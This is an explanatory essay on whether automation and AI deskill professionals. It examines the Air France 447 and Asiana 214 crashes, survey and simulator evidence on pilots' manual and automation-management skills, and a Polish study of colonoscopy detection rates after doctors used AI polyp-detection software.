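At about 2:02 the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge at 35,000 feet. The less experienced of them, with 2,936 flying hours, was at the controls. The rest took less than five minutes:

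- At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displayed speed on the left side fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode (alternate law) without the usual protection against a stall.
- The copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds, while moving the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.
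- The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading out the warning messages, none of which identified the airspeed problem. He noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. The colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.
- At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. The copilot at the controls applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
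- The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was soon falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its engines working normally. The measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning, and it stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning came back.
- The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. No one on the flight deck had identified the stall.

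The case resembles the simulator evidence in some ways. In the previous 30 days, the three pilots had together logged 157 hours but made only six landings, which is typical of the long-haul groups in Germany. The first inputs were also a failure of hand control. According to the BEA, the situation called for moderate inputs, mostly to keep the wings level. The BEA also cites an internal Air France safety report, which found that long-haul pilots, and pilots who had trained from scratch for the airline, sometimes had poor piloting skills.

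But the accident is poor evidence that the pilots had lost a skill through disuse. It is at least as much a case of never-skilling as of deskilling, because it is unclear whether they had ever had the skill they needed. Neither copilot had trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. They had practised approaching a stall in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, but at about 10,000 feet and when they expected it. They had also done an unreliable-airspeed exercise some months before the flight, but without the many messages they faced over the Atlantic.

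Misdiagnosis was also much of what went wrong, and a pilot with excellent hand control could still have held the wrong attitude. The BEA thinks the copilot may have believed that he was flying too fast, because pilots had learned to associate the shaking that precedes a stall with excessive speed as well. The flight director, which the crew had not switched off, disappeared and came back several times, and at one point indicated that he should raise the nose. Surprise made it harder to work out what was happening.

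The investigators studied earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and these crews are the nearest thing to a comparison group. They did not apply the emergency manoeuvre either, but apparently none strayed far from their flight path. Many of them presumably flew similar long-haul schedules, so having little recent practice cannot be enough on its own to cause such an accident. It may have made this one more likely, but we cannot tell by how much from a single crash.

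On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash, overturning a 2023 acquittal, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The court cited poor pilot training and problems with the speed sensors, according to IBTimes UK's *Airbus, Air France Hit With Manslaughter Charges Over Pilot Training Failures* (2026). This fits better with the airline never having taught the skill than with pilots having lost it through automation.

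### Surveys of airlines and pilots

Surveys of manual flying mostly record opinions, which can differ widely from performance. In Gillen's study, all 30 pilots agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, but their average grades were below the licence standard on every manoeuvre.

The largest survey is the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, which covered 5,650 pilots. Some airlines required full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever conditions allowed. Many pilots had very few chances to fly by hand. IATA concluded that a significant number of pilots' skills had declined, but it based this on the pilots' own reports.

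More recent surveys suggest that little has changed. The Flight Safety Foundation's Asia Pacific centre asked airlines whether their procedures encourage manual flying, and 76% said no. Halldale's *APATS 2025 Keynote Urges Manual Flying Skills Training* (2025), a trade publisher's report on the results, says that 76% of procedures discourage manual flying, which is a stronger claim, since an airline may have no policy. Only 23% of pilots practised manual flying whenever possible, and 20% did so only in training.

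*ICAO Study* (Massy-Beresford and Broderick) reports that a working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found that many pilots rely too much on automation and are weak in basic hand-flying. The group blamed training and guidance that have not kept up with the technology.

Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy, presented another survey in 2025, prepared with Kathy Abbott of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It went to heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as 23 in one place and 22 in another. The correct number is probably 23, because the results include 30% and 17%, which match seven and four airlines out of 23. No whole number out of 22 rounds to either percentage.

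About 30% of the airlines admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand. The European airlines all claimed to know, but Advani questioned this because some of them said that their safety department, not their training department, was monitoring their pilots' manual flying.

Advani also described recorded flight data from one airline outside Europe, which are better evidence than the survey answers. After switching off the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30% of its pilots used a significant amount of rudder, though their landings were not necessarily bad. These data measure poor technique directly, but they cannot show a decline without earlier data from the same pilots.

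### Remedies

Regulators now advise airlines to give pilots more manual practice, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious than the FAA. The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-123, issued in November 2022, recommends more opportunities to fly by hand and automation policies that are not too prescriptive. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, encourages manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. It asks airlines to specify when pilots may fly by hand, taking account of workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The bulletin is not binding, and EASA decided that the problem did not warrant a mandatory directive.

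The evidence that these measures work is indirect. Pilots who land more often fly more precisely, so more practice ought to help. But none of the studies above assigned some pilots to extra hand-flying and then tested whether they improved.

Simulators are the safest place to practise. The students in Mengelkoch's experiment regained their control after two to four sessions, so a lapsed skill may come back quickly. But both extreme groups in Germany had four simulator events a year, and the captains still did not match the first officers. Haslbeck and colleagues infer that everyday flying matters more than simulator training. The captains' recent sessions had not concentrated on manual flying, which weakens this inference, since sessions that did might have narrowed the gap.

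Since Air France 447, airlines have also added training in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft departs from its intended attitude or speed. In *Lost Skills* (Pierobon, 2021), IATA's head of training credits this training with contributing to better safety. This is an informed opinion, but accident rates have many causes. Advani objects to relying on simulators because they are forgiving and cannot reproduce real surprise, which was a large part of the problem on Air France 447.

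Ordinary flights let pilots practice in real conditions, but they don't cover every skill. Pilots must use automation above a certain altitude, so they can learn to hand-fly at high cruising altitudes only in a simulator. More manual landings would not have given the crew of Air France 447 the high-altitude hand-flying experience they lacked.

Practising with passengers on board also carries a risk. Ebbatson opens with an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had not selected the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They switched the flight director off and continued on raw data, but the pilot could not stabilise the approach and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found that the pilot's manual flying was inadequate.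 An airline could respond to such an incident with more practice or less, and a training manager whom Pierobon quotes says that some restrict hand-flying as a result.

Even where airlines allow manual flying, pilots may avoid it because of flight data monitoring, in which airline software checks recorded flights for unusual deviations. Pilots in the IATA survey said they avoided manual flying for fear of discipline, and respondents to Advani's survey reported the same fear. The fear is rational, because a pilot flying by hand will usually deviate more than the autopilot would, and so risks being flagged to maintain a skill he may never need.

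IATA recommends that airlines keep monitoring manual flying but never use the results to punish pilots. EASA also wants airlines to use the data to check whether manual flying is making their flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly. Both recommendations depend on pilots being willing to fly by hand while their deviations are recorded. If an airline restricts hand-flying every time deviations rise, its pilots will lose practice that might have reduced those deviations.

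Voluntary practice may also mainly benefit pilots who are already good at manual flying, since less experienced pilots practise it less than experienced ones do, according to one comment in Advani's survey. The training managers were divided over whether to make some practice compulsory. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest rostering long-haul pilots on short-haul flights as well, which would give them more landings whether or not they are keen to practise.

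## Asiana 214 and the skill of managing automation

Unlike the crew of Air France 447, who had to take over from automation that had stopped working, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 misunderstood automation that was working as designed. The Boeing 777 was arriving at San Francisco from Incheon, South Korea, on 6 July 2013, in clear weather and light winds. It came in too low and too slowly and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured.

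### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

The captain flying the plane was learning the 777 after flying the Airbus A320. An instructor captain sat beside him as the monitoring pilot, whose job is to check the other pilot's flying and the aircraft's systems. A relief first officer watched from a third seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the sequence of events.

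Air traffic control had told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and were well above the normal path at that point, so the trainee had to lose both height and speed in a short distance.

He selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilot has dialled in, descending at idle thrust or climbing as needed. Less than a minute earlier, the trainee had dialled in 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

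Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the thrust wherever the pilot has set it. Roger Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing created this mode so that pilots could adjust the thrust for a while without switching the autothrottle off.

The autothrottle also enters HOLD during ordinary descents in flight level change, once the levers have been at idle for two seconds, according to the trade publisher Informa Markets. This is harmless while the autopilot is on, because the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. On flight 214 the autopilot was off, so only the pilot could control the speed, but he did not realize that he had to.

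The crew then came close to undoing the mistake by accident. The trainee asked for the flight director to be off, and the instructor switched off the one on the trainee's side. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed, according to the NTSB presentation *Operational Factors*. Some pilots briefly switched both off as an informal habit on certain approaches, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this practice.

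At 500 feet the aircraft was slightly above the correct path and at the right speed, 137 knots. But its speed was falling quickly, its thrust was still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. Under Asiana's procedures the crew should have abandoned the approach at that point, but they continued. The instructor said "speed" at 90 feet, with the aircraft at 110 knots, and added thrust too late to climb away. Cox calculates that 28 seconds passed after the speed dropped below 137 knots before anyone advanced the thrust levers.

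### What the crew had not learned

All three pilots told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft at its approach speed. The trainee believed it was "always working", even in HOLD mode, according to UPI's news report *NTSB* (2013). He said he had not felt very confident in his knowledge of the system because he felt he should study more.

His belief was nearly right, because the 777's autothrottle has a feature called wakeup that switches it on by itself if the speed stays too low for one second. But wakeup doesn't work in HOLD, and many of the 777 pilots investigators interviewed didn't know this either. Cox found that Boeing's operating manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator demonstration of wakeup didn't show how HOLD could prevent it. One Asiana instructor had run into the exception several times in flight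 and warned his students about it, including the trainee, but the company's manuals never included the warning.

The gap extended beyond one airline. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA test pilot on the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators he had not understood the feature. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think the feature was widely known.

This part of the accident was a failure of reskilling rather than deskilling, because the trainee had never properly understood HOLD.

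Deskilling may have contributed earlier in the approach, when the aircraft got too high. The radio glide slope was not available, so the trainee had to work out when to descend and slow down. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB human performance investigator William Bramble said that the thinking this requires can atrophy when pilots usually rely on precise guidance instead. This fits the study of 747 pilots, whose navigation skills had declined more than their manual control. But nobody had a record of how well the trainee used to plan such descents, and the NTSB also found that his training in visual approaches was inadequate.

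The crew's monitoring also failed. The trainee did not call out his selection of flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. None of the three pilots noticed the display change to HOLD. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low airspeed, and the trainee took at least 24. Bramble thinks the main reason was their belief about the autothrottle, because people look less often at something they expect to stay the same. The crew were also tired and busy, and each captain thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. The instructor had never supervised a trainee during his own instructor training.

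The NTSB's list of contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and the poor description of both in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The board asked for better 777 training. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it also asked the FAA to convene experts to find out which methods best teach crews how flight-path automation works. The regulator was therefore requiring pilots to have a skill when the best way to teach it was not yet settled.

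### Why modes create a new task

A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system controls and how it responds to the pilot. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, the autothrottle changes mode at 64 knots during take-off. The pilot does not select this change and may not notice it. If the pilot rejects the take-off below 64 knots and pulls the thrust levers back, the autothrottle will move them forward again towards take-off thrust unless the pilot disconnects it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

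*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes how this problem grew. Early automated systems had few modes and changed them only when the operator asked. Later systems had far more modes, including at least five for changing altitude, and could switch between modes by themselves. Some of these switches happen when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, and others protect it from danger. For example, if a 737 pilot commands too steep a climb in one mode, the system switches to another that keeps the speed safe.

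A pilot can also select a mode without meaning to. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which the pilot put the aircraft into a mode called open descent without realising it. The thrust went to idle, and the automation held the selected speed by descending too steeply. Pilots could enter that mode in at least three ways, including by pulling the speed knob while another mode was active. The details differ from those of flight 214, but in both crashes the thrust was at idle near the ground and the crew did not know what the automation was doing about speed.

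Keeping track of the automation's modes, called mode awareness, is therefore a new task, and it requires different knowledge from flying by hand. Pilots learn the feel of an aircraft by acting on it and seeing it respond, as Bainbridge observed of industrial plants. But some modes appear so rarely that a pilot may work for years without learning what they do.

### Testing what pilots knew

Sarter and Woods tested this with 20 airline pilots on a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced in automated aircraft, with an average of 1,011 hours in them. The other six were about to finish their 737-300 training and had no airline experience with automated flight decks. Each pilot flew for an hour, from Los Angeles towards San Francisco, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilot did, introduced failures and asked about situations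 there was no time to simulate.

Routine work went well. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the ordinary tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder:

- Before take-off, the researchers asked how to reject the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who did, one did not know why it was necessary.
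- Five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off, and only one could predict the whole sequence.
- Seven knew no way of getting out of the automatic approach mode once the aircraft was following the landing beams, which a pilot might have to do at once to avoid a collision. Three knew all three ways.
- When the glide slope signal failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice that its indications had disappeared, although they were looking at the display.

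Sarter and Woods chose the events to probe weaknesses they already suspected from a survey and from watching training, so these failure rates do not describe ordinary flights. Some of the results also came from questioning pilots, and a pilot who forgets a step when describing a rejected take-off might still perform it. Questioning could just as well overstate a pilot's skill, because some pilots could recite facts about the system but then failed to use them in flight. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

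Some participants had also been unaware of the gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Surveys of pilots had found fewer and milder problems than the simulator did.

The same experiment contains some evidence that pilots do reskill. These were the clearest differences between the two groups:

| Difficulty | Newly trained pilots (of 6) | Experienced pilots (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
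| Forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a target | 5 | 2 |
| Could not program a descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Did not know what too steep a climb would do | 6 | 5 |
| Had trouble using the flight computer to follow a course away from a beacon | 6 | 7 |

By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as large as the first would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The experienced pilots had also flown more hours in total, so some of their advantage may have come from general flying experience rather than from working with automation. But they could hardly have learned to program a flight computer in older aircraft.

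They also seemed to choose modes more sensibly. Soon after take-off, when there is little time to look down, 13 of the 14 followed a course with the simple controls on the front panel, and at 29,000 feet 11 of them programmed the flight computer for an unplanned descent. All six newly trained pilots used the simpler controls for a climb at low altitude, and five of the six also used them for the descent at 29,000 feet, so they mostly didn't adapt their choice to the circumstances. These figures don't support Sarter and Woods's statement that the newly trained pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation.

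Experience improved pilots' knowledge of rare events much less. Most pilots in the whole sample failed the rejected take-off question, and Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only a few tasks. This would make sense if pilots learn mainly from what happens on their flights. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with the automation until they had flown regular services for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from that experience rather than the classroom. Ordinary flights would not have taught the Asiana trainee about HOLD unless he had happened to encounter the exception.

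In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to find out whether pilots look at the mode displays. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario with difficult automation events in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the mode displays. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was actually on, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself.

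Some pilots saw a new mode on the display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. This limits what eye tracking can show about mode awareness, and *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* adds that a pilot may be aware of something without having looked directly at it. Teaching pilots to look at the mode display will not help those who don't know what HOLD implies.

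Watching speed and altitude more than modes is a reasonable habit, because it should catch any mode error that matters, whatever the cause, as long as the pilot reacts. Cox makes a similar argument about flight 214. Regardless of how the autothrottle worked, the runway was in full view, lights beside it showed that the aircraft was too low, and the crew could have landed safely by restoring normal thrust at 500 feet. He finds it hard to understand why none of them did. Their mistaken belief about the mode probably also stopped them from watching the speed, which would mean that mode awareness and basic monitoring are not independent safeguards.

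### A competency with its own grades

By the time of the crash, regulators and airlines treated managing automation as a separate skill. The joint FAA and industry PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) had spent years reviewing accidents, incidents and observations of normal flights, and had interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. In its report, delivered two months after the crash, the group found that pilots still confused modes, sometimes relied too much on automation and were sometimes reluctant to intervene. It also doubted that existing training gave crews enough knowledge and practice, or that instructors always had the background to teach the subject. Sarter and Woods were members, so the group's conclusions are not fully independent of their experiments, though it drew on much broader evidence.

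The group recommended better training in mode awareness in the short term. In the longer term, it wanted manufacturers to design flight decks with fewer and simpler modes and clearer signals when a mode changes, which would reduce how much reskilling pilots need. It also wanted airlines to base their policies on flight path management, meaning control of where the aircraft is going and how fast, with automation as one tool among several. Asiana's policy at the time was to use as much automation as possible.

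ICAO's evidence-based training programme, also introduced in 2013, divides flight path management into two competencies, one for manual control and one for automation. Airlines that use the programme grade pilots on each separately. For manual control, instructors check that the pilot flies accurately and smoothly, and can fly using only the relationship between the aircraft's attitude, speed and thrust. For automation, they check that the pilot chooses a suitable mode in good time and monitors the system, including the mode changes it makes by itself.

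Pilots also practise the two differently. They repeat some handling manoeuvres, such as dealing with an engine failure at take-off, until they do them well. They mostly practise managing automation in longer scenarios where, for instance, a late runway change forces them to reprogram the computer or switch to simpler modes. Instructors commonly grade each competency on a five-point scale, based on how many of the listed behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and how safely the flight went. Holder and Reed argue, in a study of training at four US airlines and one European airline, that instructors need specific descriptions of what to look for in order to grade consistently.

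The pilots' federation IFALPA describes the duties of monitoring as observing and interpreting the flight information, telling the other pilot about deviations and intervening when necessary. Airline procedures usually also require pilots to call out mode changes so that both know about them. An FAA presentation lists monitoring and intervention separately from manual flying and from managing automated systems.

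A grade for managing automation is weaker evidence of skill than a grade for hand-flying. An instructor can see a pilot drift off course, but can only infer whether a pilot who calls out "hold" knows that the autothrottle no longer protects the aircraft's speed. The instructor also learns what a pilot knows about a rare mode only if the scenario includes it. If Asiana's trainee had gone through a programme that graded this skill, he might have earned a good grade without anyone finding out what he believed about the autothrottle.

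### Does training work?

Training in monitoring has been slow to develop. *The Sensemaking Model for Airline Pilot Training* (2021) describes airline training as focused on the pilot who is flying, so the other pilot has to work out alone how to monitor. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) notes that very few studies have looked at the monitoring pilot either, though that pilot is half of the apparent problem. *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, which set out to design a monitoring course, identified skills that pilots had learned from experience but not from training.

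NASA researchers tested a one-hour course with 19 first officers from a US airline. The researchers taught monitoring as a cycle in which pilots ask what the aircraft should be doing, look for the answer and update their picture of the situation. Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) point out in *Monitoring for Flight Path Management* that telling pilots to pay attention would not be enough, because nobody can attend fully to the flight path for a whole duty period.

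In the test described in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021), each first officer acted as monitoring pilot on two simulated flights before the course and two after it, with 15 challenges in all. The captain was secretly part of the research team and made deliberate errors, such as asking for a flap setting at 190 knots when the limit was 170. A good monitoring pilot would point this out and wait for the aircraft to slow down. Half the pilots flew the two pairs of flights in the opposite order, so the later flights were not simply easier.

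Billman and Mumaw report that monitoring improved by a modest but statistically significant amount. The result is encouraging, but all 19 pilots took the course, and without an untrained group there is no way to tell how much they would have improved from two practice flights alone. By the second test, they may also have guessed that the captain's mistakes were deliberate. That test came straight after the course, so the improvement could have faded within weeks. The challenges were mostly about keeping to speeds and altitudes, and wrong mode selections were only one of several kinds of error, so the result is limited evidence about mode awareness in particular.

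The eye-tracking data suggest why monitoring is hard to teach. Pilots who met a challenge tended to look more at the display that mattered for it, and to shift their attention when the next challenge required a different display. Zaal and colleagues therefore question how far instructors can identify and teach fixed patterns of looking. Instructors' intuitions may also be unreliable. The airline's instructors predicted that pilots would look at the main flight display more with the flight director on, but they tended to look at it less.

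*Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* tested training based on a similar idea. The training alone did not produce the behaviour the researchers wanted and sometimes produced the opposite, though a second intervention did lead pilots to do more about contingencies. The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the training's design, so this is not strong evidence that such training cannot work. With one small positive result and one null result, nobody can yet say with confidence that monitoring courses make pilots better at monitoring.

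Pilots do learn new skills for managing automation, but most of the evidence shows them learning from experience rather than from courses, and it is strongest for situations they meet often. In rare modes, where a supervisor is most needed, most pilots may lack the skills that training manuals describe. A convincing test would randomly assign pilots to a course in mode awareness or to other training, then months later put both groups through unannounced mode changes in a simulator.

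### Why the accident rate does not settle the matter

Airline accidents have become much rarer over the decades as automation has spread. The working group wrote in 2013 that the accident rate was the lowest ever, and partly credited automated systems. If pilots were losing important skills, or failing to gain new ones, one might expect more crashes.

That doesn't follow, because automation also changes how often pilots need those skills. Suppose pilots once had to rescue one flight in 1,000 and failed in one rescue in 1,000, which makes one accident per million flights. Better automation then cuts the need for rescue to one flight in 100,000, but pilots get so little practice that they fail in one rescue in 100. The accident rate falls to one in ten million flights, even though pilots are ten times as likely to fail at a rescue. They would have to fail in one rescue in ten for the accident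 rate to return to its original level.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Calculating how often pilots fail requires counting the times they succeed, and the working group found very few sources of data on pilots who overcome a problem. The group reported that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so, but most safety data describe what went wrong. The accident rate also reflects better aircraft, procedures and training, so it does not measure how much any one skill contributed.

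The falling accident rate is good evidence that flying is safer overall with automation than it was before, and airlines would be foolish to give up automation to preserve pilots' skills. But the falling rate isn't evidence that pilots have kept those skills. It may even make the skills harder to maintain, since the working group noted that the cost of further safety measures is very difficult to justify when so few accidents are left to prevent.

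## Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Airline accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, to show whether pilots are losing skill. Colonoscopy is easier to study because hospitals perform it in large numbers, doctors can do it with or without AI, and a laboratory examines the growths they remove. Three studies have tested whether doctors who work with AI get worse at finding growths without it. A Polish study found a sharp decline within months, but studies from Japan and Norway found none.

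In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it slowly back while inspecting the bowel wall. The doctor is mostly looking for polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can become cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the box contains a real polyp.

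The software takes over only part of the search. It can mark a polyp only if the camera has it in view, so the doctor still has to wash the bowel wall and look behind its folds. If CADe causes deskilling, the skill most likely to decline is perceptual recognition, such as noticing a small, pale bump among normal tissue. Doctors who rely on the software might also expose the bowel wall less carefully.

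The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, gives the current US target as 35%. It also cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the ADR was 44.7% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7% without.

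ADR is an imperfect measure of skill. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor, because older people and men have more adenomas. A doctor who finds one of a patient's five adenomas gets the same score as a doctor who finds all five. ADR usually leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from adenomas but can also become cancer. An AI aid may also weaken the link between ADR and cancer. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that ADR probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that points out tiny adenomas could raise ADR without making the inspection more thorough.

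### The Polish study

Four Polish centres began using Olympus's CADe system in late November and December 2021, as part of a trial in which the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The equipment switched the software on and off automatically, so doctors could not save it for difficult cases. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the centres' records to compare unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software.

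Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, with the software off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

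This finding became the best-known evidence that AI deskills doctors. Lenharo (2026) writes in the *Nature* news article *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". Budzyń and colleagues write in their discussion that exposure to AI reduced the ADR, but they conclude only that it might do so. The cautious wording is better, because the ADR can also fall if the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

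### Lost skill or different patients

On 1 January 2022, shortly after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had more room for patients waiting for diagnostic examinations. They performed 795 of these in the first period and 1,382 in the second (648 without the software and 734 with it). Budzyń and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since the examination counts leave out the screening examinations that had stopped.

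Suppose the centres kept seeing the same number of patients of the original kind, with an unassisted ADR of 28.4%, and also saw 587 extra patients. By a rough calculation, the extra patients would need an ADR of about 14%, half the usual rate, to pull the overall unassisted ADR down to 22.4%.

That is about the rate these doctors found in patients under 60 (14.8%, compared with 35.6% in older patients). But the median age fell only from 62 to 59, which is too little for nearly all the extra patients to have been under 60. The later group also included more men, which should have raised the ADR. Adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

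A change of patients can therefore explain the whole fall only if the newcomers differed a lot in some other way. They may have, because they came from a waiting list, and for 37% of all patients the doctors' records give no reason for referral. The adjustment for reason for referral was also crude, separating only patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else. A change of patients seems more likely to explain part of the fall than all of it.

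The ADR in examinations with the software on was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial this software raised the ADR by about a fifth, so the rate should have been around 34% if the patients had been similar to the earlier ones and the doctors' skill had not declined.

A change of patients explains this easily, because it would lower the assisted and unassisted rates together. Improving on 22.4% by a fifth gives 27%, close to the 25.3% the doctors achieved with the software. Deskilling explains it less well, because the software should catch much of what a less attentive doctor overlooks. But if doctors took less care in exposing the bowel wall, the software would not make up for it, and both rates could fall. The numbers are too small to settle this, since the 25.3% does not differ significantly from either the 28.4% or the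 22.4%.

The results for advanced adenomas, which are large or have more abnormal cells, favour deskilling over a change in patients as the explanation. Doctors found 0.062 of them per unassisted examination before the software arrived and 0.063 afterwards. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, doctors would probably have found fewer advanced ones too. A doctor who had become less observant would still notice the large ones and miss mainly the small ones. But this result is based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after. The confidence interval includes changes of up to half in either direction, so the rate could have fallen by a fifth, as the ADR did.

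Another result suggests that the patients changed. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before and 1.92 after. If doctors had started to overlook individual adenomas, patients with several would usually still have counted towards the ADR, but with fewer adenomas found in each. The average barely changed, as it would if fewer patients had adenomas at all. This estimate is also too imprecise to be strong evidence.

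The fall was also very uneven. The counts for the later period below come from subtracting each centre's earlier figures from its published totals.

| Centre | ADR before | ADR after, software off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
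| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that better doctors had more skill to lose, but also that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without Centre 3, the ADR falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The ADR of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Much of the overall fall therefore comes from a few doctors who started with very high rates. Even so, the ADR fell at all four centres, and only four of the 19 doctors improved.

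### Skill or effort

Even if the doctors did become worse at finding adenomas without the software, they may not have lost a skill. Each had done thousands of colonoscopies before using the software, and then used it about 39 times on average in the examinations analysed. They had also used it during the start-up period, but even so, they had very little time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, whereas the pilots in earlier sections had gone years without practice.

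Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that the fall was not a natural drift over time. They say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change significantly over a short period. That is also a reason to doubt that the software changed them, though the paper doesn't apply the point to its own result. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort, which a doctor could probably reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

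Data on the length of the examinations would have helped to tell these apart, since a doctor who spends less time inspecting the bowel finds less. The researchers had none, which Zhou considers an important omission.

A 2022 eye-tracking experiment that several participants in the debate cite found that doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when CADe was on. The doctors may have been waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. A bad habit could plausibly form this way, but the experiment only measured how doctors look with the software running, so it doesn't show that the habit continues when the software is off.

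### The debate in the journal

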